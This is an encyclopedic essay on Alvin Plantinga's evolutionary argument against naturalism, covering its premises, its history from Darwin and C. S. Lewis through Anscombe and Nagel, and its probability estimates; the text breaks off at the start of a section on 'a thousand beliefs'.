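# The Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism and the Reliability of Evolved Minds

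## What does the argument say, and what does it not say?

The evolutionary argument against naturalism is an argument in the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of religion. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga first published it in 1991 and has restated it many times since. He concludes that nobody who understands the argument can rationally believe both that there is no God or anything like God and that the human mind arose by evolution. Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument works.

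Natural selection acts on what animals do. A rabbit that bolts at the sight of a fox tends to leave more offspring than one that sits still. If the rabbit has beliefs, some of them may be false, and the false ones do it no harm so long as it runs at the right moment. Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism* (2010), infers that the survival of our species guarantees at most that our behavior is adaptive, meaning that it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce where they lived. Whether our beliefs are also likely to be true depends on how beliefs and behavior are related.

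A natural objection to the argument is that false beliefs get animals killed. According to Cross, in *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism*, Plantinga accepts that knowing how to find food and escape predators does in fact improve a creature's chances of survival. He denies only that such knowledge would make any difference if creatures were purely material. The dispute is therefore about what a naturalist is entitled to expect of an evolved mind.

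### The terms

Naturalism (N) is the view that there is no God or anything like God. This is stronger than atheism, since a follower of Hegel who believes in the Absolute may be an atheist, but Plantinga would not count him as a naturalist. Plantinga's clear examples of naturalists are Bertrand Russell, Daniel Dennett and Richard Dawkins. He usually adds materialism, the claim that human beings are wholly material, because nearly all naturalists accept it. The phrase "anything like God" is vague, and Cross suspects that Plantinga's usage may exclude some people who would expect to count as naturalists, such as philosophers who believe in an immaterial mind but in no deity. The argument's target is a claim about what exists. Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, separates it from methodological naturalism, the working rule that scientists should not appeal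 to supernatural beings in their explanations. A theist can follow that rule and still reject N.

Evolution, or E, is the claim that our cognitive faculties arose through the processes that current evolutionary theory describes, chiefly natural selection and genetic drift acting on random mutation. A cognitive faculty is anything that produces beliefs, such as memory, perception or reasoning.

Reliability, or R, is the claim that the great bulk of the beliefs these faculties produce are true. Plantinga suggests that at least three quarters would have to be. He allows for many errors in areas such as speculative physics, or where envy and greed interfere. Reliability also depends on how the faculties would perform in other circumstances. Plantinga calls a thermometer stuck at 72 degrees Fahrenheit unreliable even in a city where it is nearly always 72 degrees, because it would give the same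 reading in any other weather.

The content of a belief is what the person believes about the world, and it determines whether the belief is true or false. *Naturalism vs. Evolution* (Internet Infidels, 2007), an essay by Plantinga, gives the example of a man in an armchair who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge. For a materialist, that belief is a structure in his nervous system, with a certain number of neurons connected in a certain way and firing at a certain rate. The belief also has content, that there is a beer in the fridge, and we ordinarily think this content helps explain why he gets up.

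A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. A card drawn from a full pack has a one in thirteen chance of being a king, but if we know it is a jack, queen or king, the chance is one in three. P(R | N&E) is the probability that our faculties are reliable (R), given naturalism (N) and evolution (E). It measures how strongly N and E alone would lead us to expect reliable faculties, and it can be low even if our faculties are in fact reliable.

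A defeater is a new belief that makes it irrational to keep holding another. In Plantinga's example, you know that a man is a lifeguard and conclude that he swims very well. Then you learn that he is Frisian, and that 45 percent of Frisian lifeguards are poor swimmers. You are no longer entitled to be confident that he swims well, although on those figures he probably isn't a poor swimmer. The reasonable thing is to have no opinion until you learn more.

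### The five steps

In *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011), the book with his fullest recent statement of the argument, Plantinga sets it out in five steps, which Cross reports. In slightly plainer words they run:

1. The probability of R, given N and E, is low.
2. A person who accepts N and E, and also accepts step 1, thereby acquires a defeater for R.
3. Once she has a defeater for R, she has one for all her other beliefs too, and her belief in N and E is among them.
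4. If accepting N and E gives a person a defeater for N and E, then the combination is self-defeating.
5. So nobody can rationally accept N and E together.

Philosophers call step 1 the probability premise and step 2 the defeat premise, and the argument depends mainly on these two. The case for the probability premise is that if beliefs are physical structures, their physical properties alone seem to cause the body's movements, so selection would not favor beliefs with true contents over beliefs with false ones. The case for the defeat premise rests on an analogy with a person who believes she has swallowed a drug that severely impairs most people's judgment.

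The probability premise and the defeat premise are separate claims. A low conditional probability does not by itself defeat a belief. A poker player has about one chance in 54,000 of being dealt four aces in a fair deal, but if she sees four aces in her hand, she should believe she has them. Similarly, someone could fully accept the probability premise and still trust her mind because she has other reasons to trust it. Plantinga has to show that the reliability of our minds is unlike the case of the aces, and he tries to do so with the defeat premise.

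In step 3, Plantinga argues that if a person has lost the right to think her cognitive faculties reliable, she has also lost the right to all her beliefs, because they all come from those faculties. That includes her belief in naturalism and evolution. Plantinga says this belief "shoots itself in the foot" in the summary from his 2011 book, which William (2012) reproduces in *Plantinga Summarises the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*.

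Plantinga does not always divide the argument in the same way. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Religion and Science*, has three premises and a conclusion and omits the separate remark about self-defeat. More importantly, in many versions the premise is that the probability of R is "low or inscrutable", where an inscrutable probability is one that a person is in no position to estimate. This wording answers an easy objection. A naturalist might protest that nobody could work out how likely evolution was to produce reliable minds, and Plantinga replies that this ignorance would be just as damaging to the naturalist's position. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the argument requires nothing stronger than inscrutability. That makes the probability premise easier to defend but requires a stronger defeat premise, on which mere ignorance of a probability can defeat a belief.

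### What the argument leaves alone

The argument raises a worry only about unguided evolution, though its name often leads people to take it for an argument against evolution itself. Plantinga says he is not attacking the theory, or the claim that humans descend from simian ancestors, and he sees no similar difficulty in combining evolution with belief in God. If God guided the process toward creatures capable of knowledge, reliable minds would be no surprise. Plantinga (2013), in his *Précis to Where the Conflict Really Lies*, calls the scientific theory neutral on whether anyone guides evolution.

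Plantinga argues that the randomness of mutations does not settle whether God arranged them. Biologists call mutations random in a limited sense, meaning that they do not arise from the organism's own design plan and do not ordinarily help it to live. Cross remarks that on some stronger readings of randomness, it is unclear whether Plantinga accepts the theory of evolution, as he says he does. His point affects how well theism fits with evolution, but it does little to help the naturalist, whose position is the one under attack and who thinks evolution is unguided on either reading.

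The argument also does not conclude that naturalism is false. Cross explains the difference between being false and being irrational to believe with a sentence made famous by the philosopher G. E. Moore: "I don't believe it's raining but as a matter of fact it is." Sentences of this form are often true, since it often rains without people noticing, but nobody could sensibly believe one about himself. Plantinga thinks that naturalism combined with evolution is similar. It might be true, and even have overwhelming evidence for it, but it would still be irrational to believe for anyone who saw what followed from it. Cross also notes a limit to the comparison. Moore's sentence is about the speaker's own beliefs, so believing it immediately creates a conflict. Naturalism and evolution do not mention belief in this way, so Plantinga needs his two premises to create one.

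The conclusion is about naturalism and evolution together, so a person could respond by giving up either one. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga argues that a naturalist cannot save naturalism by giving up evolution. If naturalism is true, he says, then evolution almost certainly is too, because naturalists have no other serious account of where living things came from. This claim is separate from the argument's five steps, but few naturalists would want to dispute it.

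It is less clear what a convinced naturalist should do next. In a summary printed with Plantinga (2000), *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, the philosopher Paul Draper says Plantinga recommends that she exchange naturalism for theism. Cross answers that the argument gives her no rational way to do so. She would need a reason to give up naturalism, and any reason would come from the faculties she no longer trusts. Cross seems to be right if step 3 undermines all her beliefs, as Plantinga says, because she would then have no grounds for adopting a new one.

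Like nearly everyone, Plantinga takes our faculties to be reliable over a broad range of subjects, so it is also a misreading to have him say that human beliefs are mostly false. As a Christian, he thinks he can explain this reliability: God made human beings capable of knowledge. The low probability in step 1 is conditional on N and E, so a person who rejects N can infer nothing from it about her own mind. Even the naturalist is not supposed to conclude that her beliefs are false. The extract from 2000 is explicit that rationality requires her to stop believing R but not to believe its denial, which puts her in the same position as the person who has heard about Frisian lifeguards.

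Plantinga limits the charge of irrationality to people who know the argument and see how naturalism and evolution bear on reliability. It does not apply to a biologist who is a naturalist but has never thought about the matter. In the extract from 2000, Plantinga also applies the same reasoning beyond naturalists, to David Hume, whom he reads as having no view at all about where human minds came from. He argues that someone in that position cannot say how likely her faculties are to be reliable given their origin, and so she too has a defeater for R. Declining to take sides between naturalism and theism would then not avoid the problem.

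### How the argument developed

"An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism" appeared in the journal *Logos* in 1991. In 1993 the argument became the closing chapter of Plantinga's book *Warrant and Proper Function*, titled "Is Naturalism Irrational?" Robbins (1994), an early respondent, used the same title for his reply.

Plantinga presented these first versions alongside what he called the preliminary argument, which, unlike the main argument, aimed to show that naturalism is false. Roughly, he took the reliability of our minds as a known fact, argued that it would be improbable if naturalism and evolution were both true, and counted it as evidence against them. He later admitted that in one step he had confused the probability of R by itself with its probability given our background knowledge. He published a repair in 2000 and maintained that the mistake didn't affect the main argument,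 but the preliminary argument has disappeared from later presentations. Cross wonders whether it gave rise to the name "argument against naturalism", which fits the surviving argument rather badly.

In 1994 Plantinga wrote a long reply to his early critics, "Naturalism Defeated". It circulated as a manuscript and was still unpublished in 2000, when he cited it in *Warranted Christian Belief*. James Beilby's 2002 volume *Naturalism Defeated?* takes its title from the manuscript and contains eleven critical essays and Plantinga's replies. Beilby sorted the essays into four groups by what they attack. One group disputes the probability premise, another disputes the defeat premise, and the other two concern which background information a naturalist may take into account and how defeaters work in general.

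Andrew Bailey's bibliography *Papers by Alvin Plantinga* (2026) lists several further papers on the subject over the next decade. In 2011 Plantinga restated the argument in a chapter of *Where the Conflict Really Lies*, the source of the five steps above, and in the article "Content and Natural Selection". Skeptic Ink's *Latest version EAAN paper* (2010) reports that Plantinga defines naturalism a little more loosely in the article, so that a naturalist may even believe in a God that has no effect on the world. In the article, which has also appeared in Turkish as *Naturalizme Karşı Evrimsel Argüman II* (2023), Plantinga asks whether a naturalist could hold some further belief that would stop the defeater from arising. The obvious candidate is a theory of how brain states get their contents, but Plantinga argues that none of the existing theories would stop it.

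Over these two decades, Plantinga kept the same conclusion but repeatedly changed his support for the probability premise. Cross complains that the changes are hard to follow because Plantinga introduces new considerations without expressly withdrawing the old ones. A critic can refute one version and find that Plantinga now defends the premise on different grounds. Plantinga concedes in his own encyclopedia entry that there is "nothing like consensus" about the argument. Cross thinks there won't be one soon, because the premises depend on questions that philosophers disagree about for independent reasons, including whether anyone has a good naturalistic theory of content and how much a belief's origin should count against it.

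## Who doubted evolved minds before Plantinga, and how did their arguments differ?

### Darwin's letter

In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), Plantinga called his worry "Darwin's Doubt" and supported it with a letter that Charles Darwin wrote nine months before he died. The letter, *To William Graham 3 July 1881*, was a reply to *The Creed of Science*, a new book by William Graham, a philosopher and lecturer in mathematics. Darwin rejected Graham's view that laws of nature imply a purpose, but said that Graham had expressed Darwin's own "inward conviction" that the universe is not the result of chance. He then described a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind that had developed from the minds of lower animals were "of any value or at all trustworthy". He asked whether anyone would trust a monkey's convictions, if monkeys have any.

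Plantinga originally took Darwin to be doubting human cognitive faculties in general. The sentence allows that reading because Darwin doesn't limit the word "convictions". However, he had just mentioned one conviction, about the universe and chance, and the doubt explains why he would not rely on it. Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, found similarly limited doubts in Darwin's other writings. In 1860 Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray that a dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton as a human being on God's design. In his autobiography he asked whether the human mind could be trusted to draw "such grand conclusions" as the existence of a First Cause. In August 1881 he told the civil servant Thomas Farrer that he put little faith in "the so-called intuitions of the human mind", because it had developed from an animal's mind.

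The letter to Farrer is the best evidence for the narrow reading. Darwin says there that he "cannot doubt" that the human mind developed in this way. As Wollen points out, he would be contradicting himself if he thought that evolution undermined every belief, including belief in evolution. Plantinga later accepted that Darwin probably had religious and philosophical convictions in mind, rather than everyday ones. Darwin used the doubt to question his own inclination to see a mind behind the universe, whereas Plantinga uses it against people who deny that there is one.

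Graham, in *From William Graham [before 5 August 1881]*, answered that he failed to see the force of the argument. He wrote that our powers of reasoning also developed from those of animals and that surely nobody thinks worse of them for that, so he saw no reason to treat intuition differently. Darwin could have replied that we can check reasoning against evidence but cannot check an intuition about the whole universe. But then the main reason for doubt would be the lack of a check, and the animal ancestry would add little. Plantinga agrees with Graham that the doubt does not stop at intuition, but Graham concluded that it has no force anywhere, whereas Plantinga concludes that, for a naturalist, it extends to everything.

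### The argument from reason

Other writers made arguments about human reason as a whole, a family that philosophers now call the argument from reason. These writers all claimed that if naturalism were true, nobody could believe anything for good reasons, including naturalism itself.

Arthur Balfour, later the British prime minister, gave an early version of the argument in *The Foundations of Belief* (1895) and returned to it in *Theism and Humanism* (1915). He argued that on the naturalist's account, every belief goes back to causes that are not reasons and do not tend to produce truth. Natural selection does not help, because it preserved whatever promoted life on the surface of one small planet. If that process had also given us senses fit to grasp nature in all its complexity, Balfour thought, it would be a coincidence no novelist would dare to use. His is the early version closest to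 Plantinga's, since he asked how likely selection is to produce minds fit for science, but he did not develop the question into an argument about probabilities.

J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, made his argument without appealing to evolution. In *Possible Worlds* (1927) he wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his mental processes, he had no reason to suppose his beliefs were true. They might be chemically sound, but that would not make them logically sound, so he would also have no reason to suppose that his brain was made of atoms.

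Haldane withdrew the argument in 1954, in an article called "I Repent an Error", because computing machines had changed his mind. Physical laws determine everything that happens inside a calculator, and it still adds correctly. The example is a good answer to the argument as he had put it, because it shows that a process can obey the laws of physics and the rules of arithmetic at once. A defender can reply that engineers designed the calculator to follow those rules, and that evolution had no engineer. But a defender who says this concedes that physical determination doesn't prevent correct results, and the dispute becomes whether an undesigned process was likely to produce them.

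### Lewis's first version

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, made the argument famous in *Miracles* (1947). He defined naturalism as the doctrine that nature is all there is, a single interlocked system that produces every event as a necessary result (first edition, republished by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015). His definition differs from Plantinga's. Lewis's naturalist could accept a god who emerged within nature, as human minds did, but not one who stood outside it and made it.

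Lewis began by claiming that everything we know beyond our immediate sensations depends on inference. He then compared two explanations of why a man thinks a dog is dangerous. In one, the man has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. In the other, the dog is black, and he has feared black dogs since one bit him in childhood. The second explanation discredits his belief, and Lewis drew from such cases the rule that no thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it. He said we apply this rule whenever we ignore a man with delirium tremens who reports that the house is full of snakes. Lewis argued that if naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought, so the naturalist must reject naturalism by the same rule.

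Lewis considered the reply that natural selection would have weeded out people whose thoughts were mostly false. He answered that we know about natural selection only by inference, so the naturalist is relying on the kind of reasoning that is in question. The step from "this way of thinking is useful" to "it is at least partly true" is also an inference. Lewis's answer depends on his rule. Someone who rejects the rule has no reason to stop trusting inference, and may use it to explain how minds evolved, as he would to explain anything else.

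### Anscombe's objections

Elizabeth Anscombe, a student of Wittgenstein, criticized the chapter in a paper to Oxford's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948, with Lewis present. She was a Catholic and saw no good reason to accept naturalism, but she argued that Lewis had not refuted it. The philosopher Victor Reppert, a defender of Lewis, divides her criticism into three objections in *The Argument from Reason and Lewis's Post-Anscombe Revision* (Dangerous Idea, 2006).

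Lewis had failed to distinguish irrational causes from non-rational ones. An irrational cause, such as wishful thinking, works against good reasoning. The movement of atoms is non-rational, and neither follows reason nor conflicts with it. In a passage that Dangerous Idea (2007) quotes, Anscombe says that a causal explanation counts against a thought when we know that opinions with that sort of cause are "always or usually unreasonable". We know this about delirium because we have compared what the patients report with what is in the room. We don't know this about brain events in general, which occur during both good and bad reasoning. Bede's Journal's *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013), which defends Lewis on most points, concedes this point.

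Anscombe also asked what Lewis could mean by doubting whether reasoning as such is valid. We learn the word "valid" by contrasting good arguments with bad ones, and a naturalist can explain and apply that contrast as well as anyone else. So it makes no sense to ask whether valid reasoning might itself be invalid.

Her main objection concerned the words "why" and "because". Someone who asks why a person holds a belief may want a physical cause, the logical support for the belief, a psychological account, or the story of how the person came to hold it. A complete answer to one of these questions need not compete with an answer to another. Suppose a physiologist could trace every event in a student's brain while she proves a theorem. This would explain why her hand wrote the last line, but her proof would still be valid, and she could still give her reasons if asked. For Anscombe, a person's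 reasons are "what is elicited from someone whom we ask to explain himself", and not causes that an investigator might discover. If the reasons are good and really are the person's own, the thought is rational whatever its causes.

### Lewis's revision

Lewis accepted part of this at once. In a note printed with Anscombe's paper, he admitted that "valid" was a bad word for what he meant. In 1959 he rewrote most of the chapter for a new edition. Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, compared the two versions and found that Lewis kept the first six paragraphs, replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones, and removed the word "irrational" from the chapter.

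Lewis based the new chapter, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism* (1960), on the distinction Anscombe had urged between causes and grounds. "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday" gives a cause. "Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up yet" gives a ground, meaning a reason for believing he is ill. Lewis argued that reasoning needs both at once. Without a ground, the conclusion could be true only by luck, and without a cause, nobody would come to think it. He then asked what the existence of a ground has to do with someone actually coming to hold the belief.

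Lewis answered that one thought can cause another when the thinker sees that the first is a ground for the second. Being a ground is not enough, or we would draw every conclusion that follows from everything we think. He concluded that in an act of knowing, the truth known must determine the belief. Similarly, he said, a ringing in the ears is not hearing if a bad cold fully explains it. He thought that naturalism offers a full explanation of our thinking that leaves out seeing such grounds, and so implies that there is no reasoning.

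Lewis also gave a new answer about evolution, writing that natural selection can improve our responses to things but can never turn them into insight. Good eyes respond to light better than a light-sensitive spot does, but having them is not the same as knowing what light is. A creature conditioned to enjoy only what was useful and dislike only what was dangerous might survive as well as one that reasoned. Plantinga makes a similar point about behavior and belief, but he calls it improbable that selection would produce reason, while Lewis thought it inconceivable.

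The revision deals with Anscombe's complaint about irrational causes by dropping the phrase, but her main objection is harder to meet. Bede's Journal's *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) argues on Lewis's behalf that if natural causes were going to produce the belief anyway, the person's reasons made no difference and were not really hers. This is a fair challenge to Anscombe's account, since we ordinarily think that people change their minds because of an argument. But a naturalist can accept that reasons have effects. Pints with Jack (2023) reports the reply of the philosopher David Kyle Johnson, who appeals to the theory that mental events are brain events. On that theory, the student's grasp of her premises is one of the physical causes of her conclusion, and she would not have reached the conclusion without it. A complete physical explanation then includes her reasoning, described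 in different terms. This leaves open whether the content of a brain event makes any difference to what it causes, a question that comes up again with Plantinga's probability premise.

In *Metaphysics and Philosophy of Mind*, Anscombe (1981) still thought her criticisms just, but said that in making them she had not recognized how deep the problem was. She called Lewis's new chapter "much less slick" and agreed that nobody had yet explained how the grounds for a belief are connected with its actually occurring. She also complained that Lewis had never examined his idea of a "full explanation", or explored what it would be for the thing known to determine the act of knowing. Both complaints seem right. Lewis identified a real problem, but he needed an account of those two ideas to show that no naturalist could solve it. His own solution, that divine reason illuminates the human mind, does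 not explain how grounds and beliefs are connected either.

### Later versions

The American philosopher Richard Taylor illustrated the doubt with an example in his textbook *Metaphysics* (1963). A train passenger sees white stones on a hillside that spell out a message welcoming him to Wales. The stones might have rolled into that pattern by accident, but if he believes they did, he cannot reasonably take them as evidence that he is entering Wales. We rely on our senses to tell us about the world, and Taylor thought it would be similarly irrational to do so while believing that they arose with no purpose.

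Taylor claimed only that the passenger would have lost his reason for the belief about Wales, not that the belief would be false. In Plantinga's terms, the belief about the stones is a defeater. The weakness of the example is that a landslide produces the same pattern wherever the train is, while our eyes respond to what is in front of them. Natural selection has also kept the kinds of eyes that helped their owners. A naturalist can therefore accept Taylor's point about the stones but deny that it applies to our eyes.

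Reppert revived Lewis's version in *C. S. Lewis's Dangerous Idea* (2003). He keeps the rule that a belief does not come from rational inference if non-rational causes fully explain it, and a critic at Internet Infidels thinks all of Reppert's arguments depend on this premise. Reppert considers it a weak argument that naturalism would leave us unable to answer the skeptic, because probably nobody can answer a thoroughgoing skeptic, and a theist who tried would have to rely on reasoning too. His main change is therefore to start by assuming that people do reach true conclusions by reasoning, and to ask which view of the world best explains this. This approach avoids Anscombe's objection about validity, but it replaces the charge that naturalism refutes itself with a comparison between theories, in which theism needs to offer its own explanation.

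One could respond to Reppert's rule that non-rational causes in the distant past produced creatures whose present beliefs have rational causes. Replying to the philosopher Peter van Inwagen on Dangerous Idea (2017), Reppert objects that naturalists cannot say this, because they hold that physical causes form a closed system and that everything else depends on them, so reasons could not begin to contribute later. His objection succeeds only if a physical cause cannot also be a rational one, but on Johnson's identity theory, it can be.

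The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, raised this doubt without any religious purpose in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). He agrees with Plantinga that applying evolutionary theory to our own minds should weaken our confidence in them, though he thinks it need not destroy that confidence completely. Nagel treats perception and reasoning differently. We can coherently say that our senses are reliable because reliable senses helped our ancestors survive, since we use reason to assess that explanation. We cannot support reason itself in this way. A person who notices that two of her beliefs contradict each other sees directly that one of them must be false, and her justification for thinking so could not come from an account of her ancestors.

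Nagel takes our capacity for reason as a fact that any adequate theory of nature has to explain. He rejects both theism and standard materialism, and suggests that nature may contain laws that tend toward the development of life and mind without anyone having intended it. He offers this as a possibility rather than a worked-out theory. His position shows that a person could accept the doubt about evolved minds without believing in God.

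### Impossible or improbable?

Haldane and Lewis argued that if naturalism is true, there is no such thing as reasoning, and most of Reppert's case supports this claim. Plantinga's probability premise is a different claim, that naturalism makes reliable reasoning improbable. Nagel discusses both, asking how natural selection was likely to produce creatures able to discover deep truths about the world and also how a faculty of reason could be part of nature at all. The Potato Philosopher (2019) also separates the two issues in its list of Reppert's assumptions about reasoning. One item is that the content of our thoughts helps to cause other thoughts, and another is that our reasoning is systematically reliable.

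Lewis's claim of impossibility does not depend on evolution. *The Self Defeat of Naturalism* notes that he argues against every kind of naturalist, while Plantinga argues against those who accept evolution. If Lewis were right, naturalism would be false, since people do reason. But his claim is easier to refute than Plantinga's, because one credible account of how a physical process could be a piece of reasoning would be enough. That account would not refute Plantinga, who can allow that a purely material creature might reason well and still maintain that unguided evolution was unlikely to produce one.

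Anscombe's objections therefore weaken Plantinga's argument less than Lewis's, but one of them indicates what Plantinga has to prove. She held that the causes of a belief discredit it only if we know that such causes usually produce false beliefs. Plantinga tries to show this by claiming that reliable minds are improbable, given naturalism and evolution. The weaker claim, that nobody can estimate the probability, would not meet her condition.

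## Why would unguided evolution make reliable minds improbable?

Plantinga argues for the probability premise by asking readers to imagine creatures much like us on a planet much like Earth. They form beliefs, reason and change their minds, and they evolved without guidance from God or anyone else. He asks how likely it is that most of their beliefs are true. He uses another species because we already trust our own minds, and that trust, which is not part of naturalism (N) or evolution (E), could bias our answer in our favor. He thinks the answer should also apply to us, since our faculties have the same kind of origin.

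In his 2010 chapter, Plantinga starts from the philosopher Patricia Churchland's claim that a nervous system enables an animal to succeed at feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing, and that truth "definitely takes the hindmost". How likely creatures are to have reliable faculties then depends on how their beliefs are related to behavior, so Plantinga lists the possible relations and estimates the likelihood for each.

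### Four relations between belief and behavior

The four possibilities exclude one another, and between them they cover every case:

1. The creatures' beliefs do not cause their behavior.
2. Their beliefs cause behavior, but the content of the beliefs plays no part in this.
3. Their beliefs cause behavior through their content, and the creatures would be better off without them.
4. Their beliefs cause behavior through their content, and this helps the creatures survive and reproduce.

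Plantinga calls the first possibility epiphenomenalism. The word comes from a debate about consciousness, which the Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley compared to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which has no effect on the engine. If beliefs are like this, nerve impulses move the creatures' limbs and beliefs play no part, so a creature with absurd beliefs could move exactly as a sensible one does. Selection could not then weed out the absurd beliefs. Plantinga concludes that the probability of reliable faculties (R) is low in this case, or else inscrutable.

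Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that two things can occur together without either causing the other. In some human populations, for example, anemia and resistance to malaria occur together because the same gene produces both. Similarly, one event in a creature's brain might make it run and also give it the true belief that a predator is near. We therefore cannot infer a low probability of reliable beliefs merely from the claim that beliefs have no effects, although this does not show that the creatures' beliefs would be true. Fitelson and Sober add that Plantinga, in a note to his 1994 manuscript, had already called the probability inscrutable for the case where brain events cause both beliefs and actions. The version in his 1993 book had five possibilities because it listed this case separately from the case where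 beliefs have no causal connection with behavior.

The second possibility is semantic epiphenomenalism, on which beliefs cause behavior but their content does not. A man's belief that there is beer in the fridge sends him to the kitchen because the belief is a structure in his brain with connections to his muscles. The same structure would have sent him there even if it had been the belief that the moon is square. Whether a belief is true depends on its content, so if content has no effect on behavior, neither does truth. Plantinga again rates the probability of R as low.

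He gives the third possibility little attention. He says reliable faculties would be fairly improbable in that case, but the case is so unlikely that it hardly affects the overall probability.

The fourth possibility, the commonsense view of our own beliefs, seems the most favorable to the naturalist. Plantinga argues that it is less favorable than it looks, because false beliefs combined with odd desires can also produce useful behavior. In his example, a prehistoric man runs from a tiger because he thinks this is the best way to pet it. However, Plantinga wants to "concede as much as possible to the opposition", so he allows that the probability of R here may be as high as 0.9.

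### The first calculation

To combine these estimates, Plantinga uses the law of total probability. If something can happen in several cases that exclude one another, its overall probability is a weighted average: we take its probability in each case, multiply by the probability of that case, and add up the results. He leaves out the third possibility, and he merges the first two because content has no effect on behavior in either. Let C be the claim that content does affect behavior, and ¬C the claim that it doesn't. Then:

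P(R | N&E) = P(C | N&E) × P(R | N&E&C) + P(¬C | N&E) × P(R | N&E&¬C)

Plantinga suggests a probability of 0.7 that content has no effect, which leaves 0.3 for the claim that it has one. He puts the probability of reliable faculties at 0.9 if content affects behavior and at 0.2 if it doesn't. The result is:

P(R | N&E) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41

He calls the idea of an exact calculation "laughable" and his own figures "the merest approximations". He thinks that anyone who declines to estimate them should regard the total as inscrutable, and that this is enough for his argument.

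Plantinga also says that we could change the figures a good deal without changing the result much, and he gives two examples. If reliable faculties are certain whenever content affects behavior, the total rises only to 0.44. If content is as likely to affect behavior as not, the total rises to 0.55. The second example does not support him, because he had just described the total as less than one half "at any rate". With his 0.9 and 0.2, the total stays below one half only when the probability that content has no effect is above about 57 percent.

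The probability of semantic epiphenomenalism matters more than any of the others. In his 2011 article "Content and Natural Selection", Plantinga raises it to 0.9. He again puts the probability of R at 0.2 if semantic epiphenomenalism is true, and allows that R may be certain if it is false, which gives a total of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. A naturalist who finds it obvious that content affects behavior would set the probability of semantic epiphenomenalism near zero and get a total close to 0.9 or 1. The first calculation is therefore only as good as the case for semantic epiphenomenalism. According to a review of *Naturalism Defeated*, a 2002 volume of essays on the argument, this is apparently Plantinga's crucial reason for the probability premise.

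### Why materialism seems to leave content with nothing to do

The case for semantic epiphenomenalism starts from materialism. If a belief is a structure of neurons, physiologists can use its physical properties to explain how impulses travel from the brain along the nerves and make a muscle contract. Plantinga asks what the content of the belief could add to this explanation.

Plantinga imagines changing a belief's content while keeping every physical property the same. The neurons would send the same signals to the same muscles, and the creature would make the same movement, so the content seems not to have contributed. Similarly, a dropped dictionary bruises a foot because of its weight, and it would do the same damage if all its definitions were wrong. Plantinga thinks that, if materialism is true, the content of a belief likewise has no effect on movement.

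Plantinga also appeals to the philosopher Robert Cummins, who in 1989 called semantic epiphenomenalism the "received view". This is weak support, because many philosophers have tried to explain how content could have physical effects. Plantinga mentions one of them, Fred Dretske, and calls his attempt valiant but unsuccessful.

Paul Draper challenged the starting point in his debate with Plantinga for Internet Infidels. He objected that naturalism is not the same as materialism and that a growing number of naturalists reject materialism. By materialism he meant the view that we could describe human beings completely in terms that any outside observer could use. Plantinga replied in *Against "Sensible" Naturalism* (Internet Infidels, 2007) that he meant only that human beings are material objects with no immaterial part, such as a soul. Someone can accept this weaker view and still think that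 pains and beliefs have properties that no physical description captures, so Draper's naturalists may still be materialists in Plantinga's sense. But this weaker materialism leaves open how the content of a belief is related to its physical properties, and the case for semantic epiphenomenalism depends on that relation.

### If content is a physical property

Reductive materialists hold that having a certain content is the same as having a certain physical property, which may be very complicated. For example, a belief might have the content "there is beer in the fridge" if its neurons have all the features on any one of several long lists. If the content is a physical property, it causes whatever that property causes. Plantinga's test also fails, because nobody could change the content of a belief while keeping all its physical properties the same if the content is one of those properties.

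Cross found that Plantinga gave two different answers to this objection in 2011. In the book *Where the Conflict Really Lies*, he applies the test to reductive materialism and concludes that content has no effect on behavior. He recognizes that the test describes an impossible situation for a reductive materialist, but replies that we can often learn from asking what would happen if something impossible were true. In "Content and Natural Selection", he calls the same test "of dubious relevance" and says that if content properties are physical properties, we have no reason to deny that content helps to cause behavior. Neither text mentions the disagreement, and Cross could not tell which Plantinga wrote first.

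Cross thinks the article is right. If two names refer to the same property, anything that happens because of the property under one name also happens because of it under the other. Plantinga had accepted this in a 2002 reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and in the 2010 chapter he again allowed that content affects behavior on the reductive view, so the book is the exception.

Cross suggests that the argument in the book would suit a different theory. Some materialists say only that each particular belief is a particular brain event, without identifying the property of having a content with any physical property. Such an event has both physical properties and a content, so it makes sense to ask which of them made the muscles contract. Since physical laws already connect the physical properties with the movement, the content may seem to play no part in causing it. This question doesn't arise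 for reductive materialists, because they hold that having a content is itself a physical property.

Plantinga could therefore direct the argument against non-reductive materialism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Cross agrees that semantic epiphenomenalism is much more plausible on this view. But non-reductive materialists have offered many accounts of how content can have effects, and Plantinga would have to answer these accounts before expecting their supporters to accept a figure like 0.7. Cross also suspects that only a small minority of naturalists accept both non-reductive materialism and semantic epiphenomenalism, whereas Plantinga wants his argument to apply to all naturalists who accept evolution.

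The inference from semantic epiphenomenalism to unreliable minds is also open to question. Law (2012), in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, argues that selection could favor true beliefs even if their content caused nothing, provided that a belief's effects help determine its content.

### A thousand beliefs

Plantinga's second argument for the probability premise does not depend on semantic epiphenomenalism. He grants that content affects behavior but argues that whether the content is true makes no difference.

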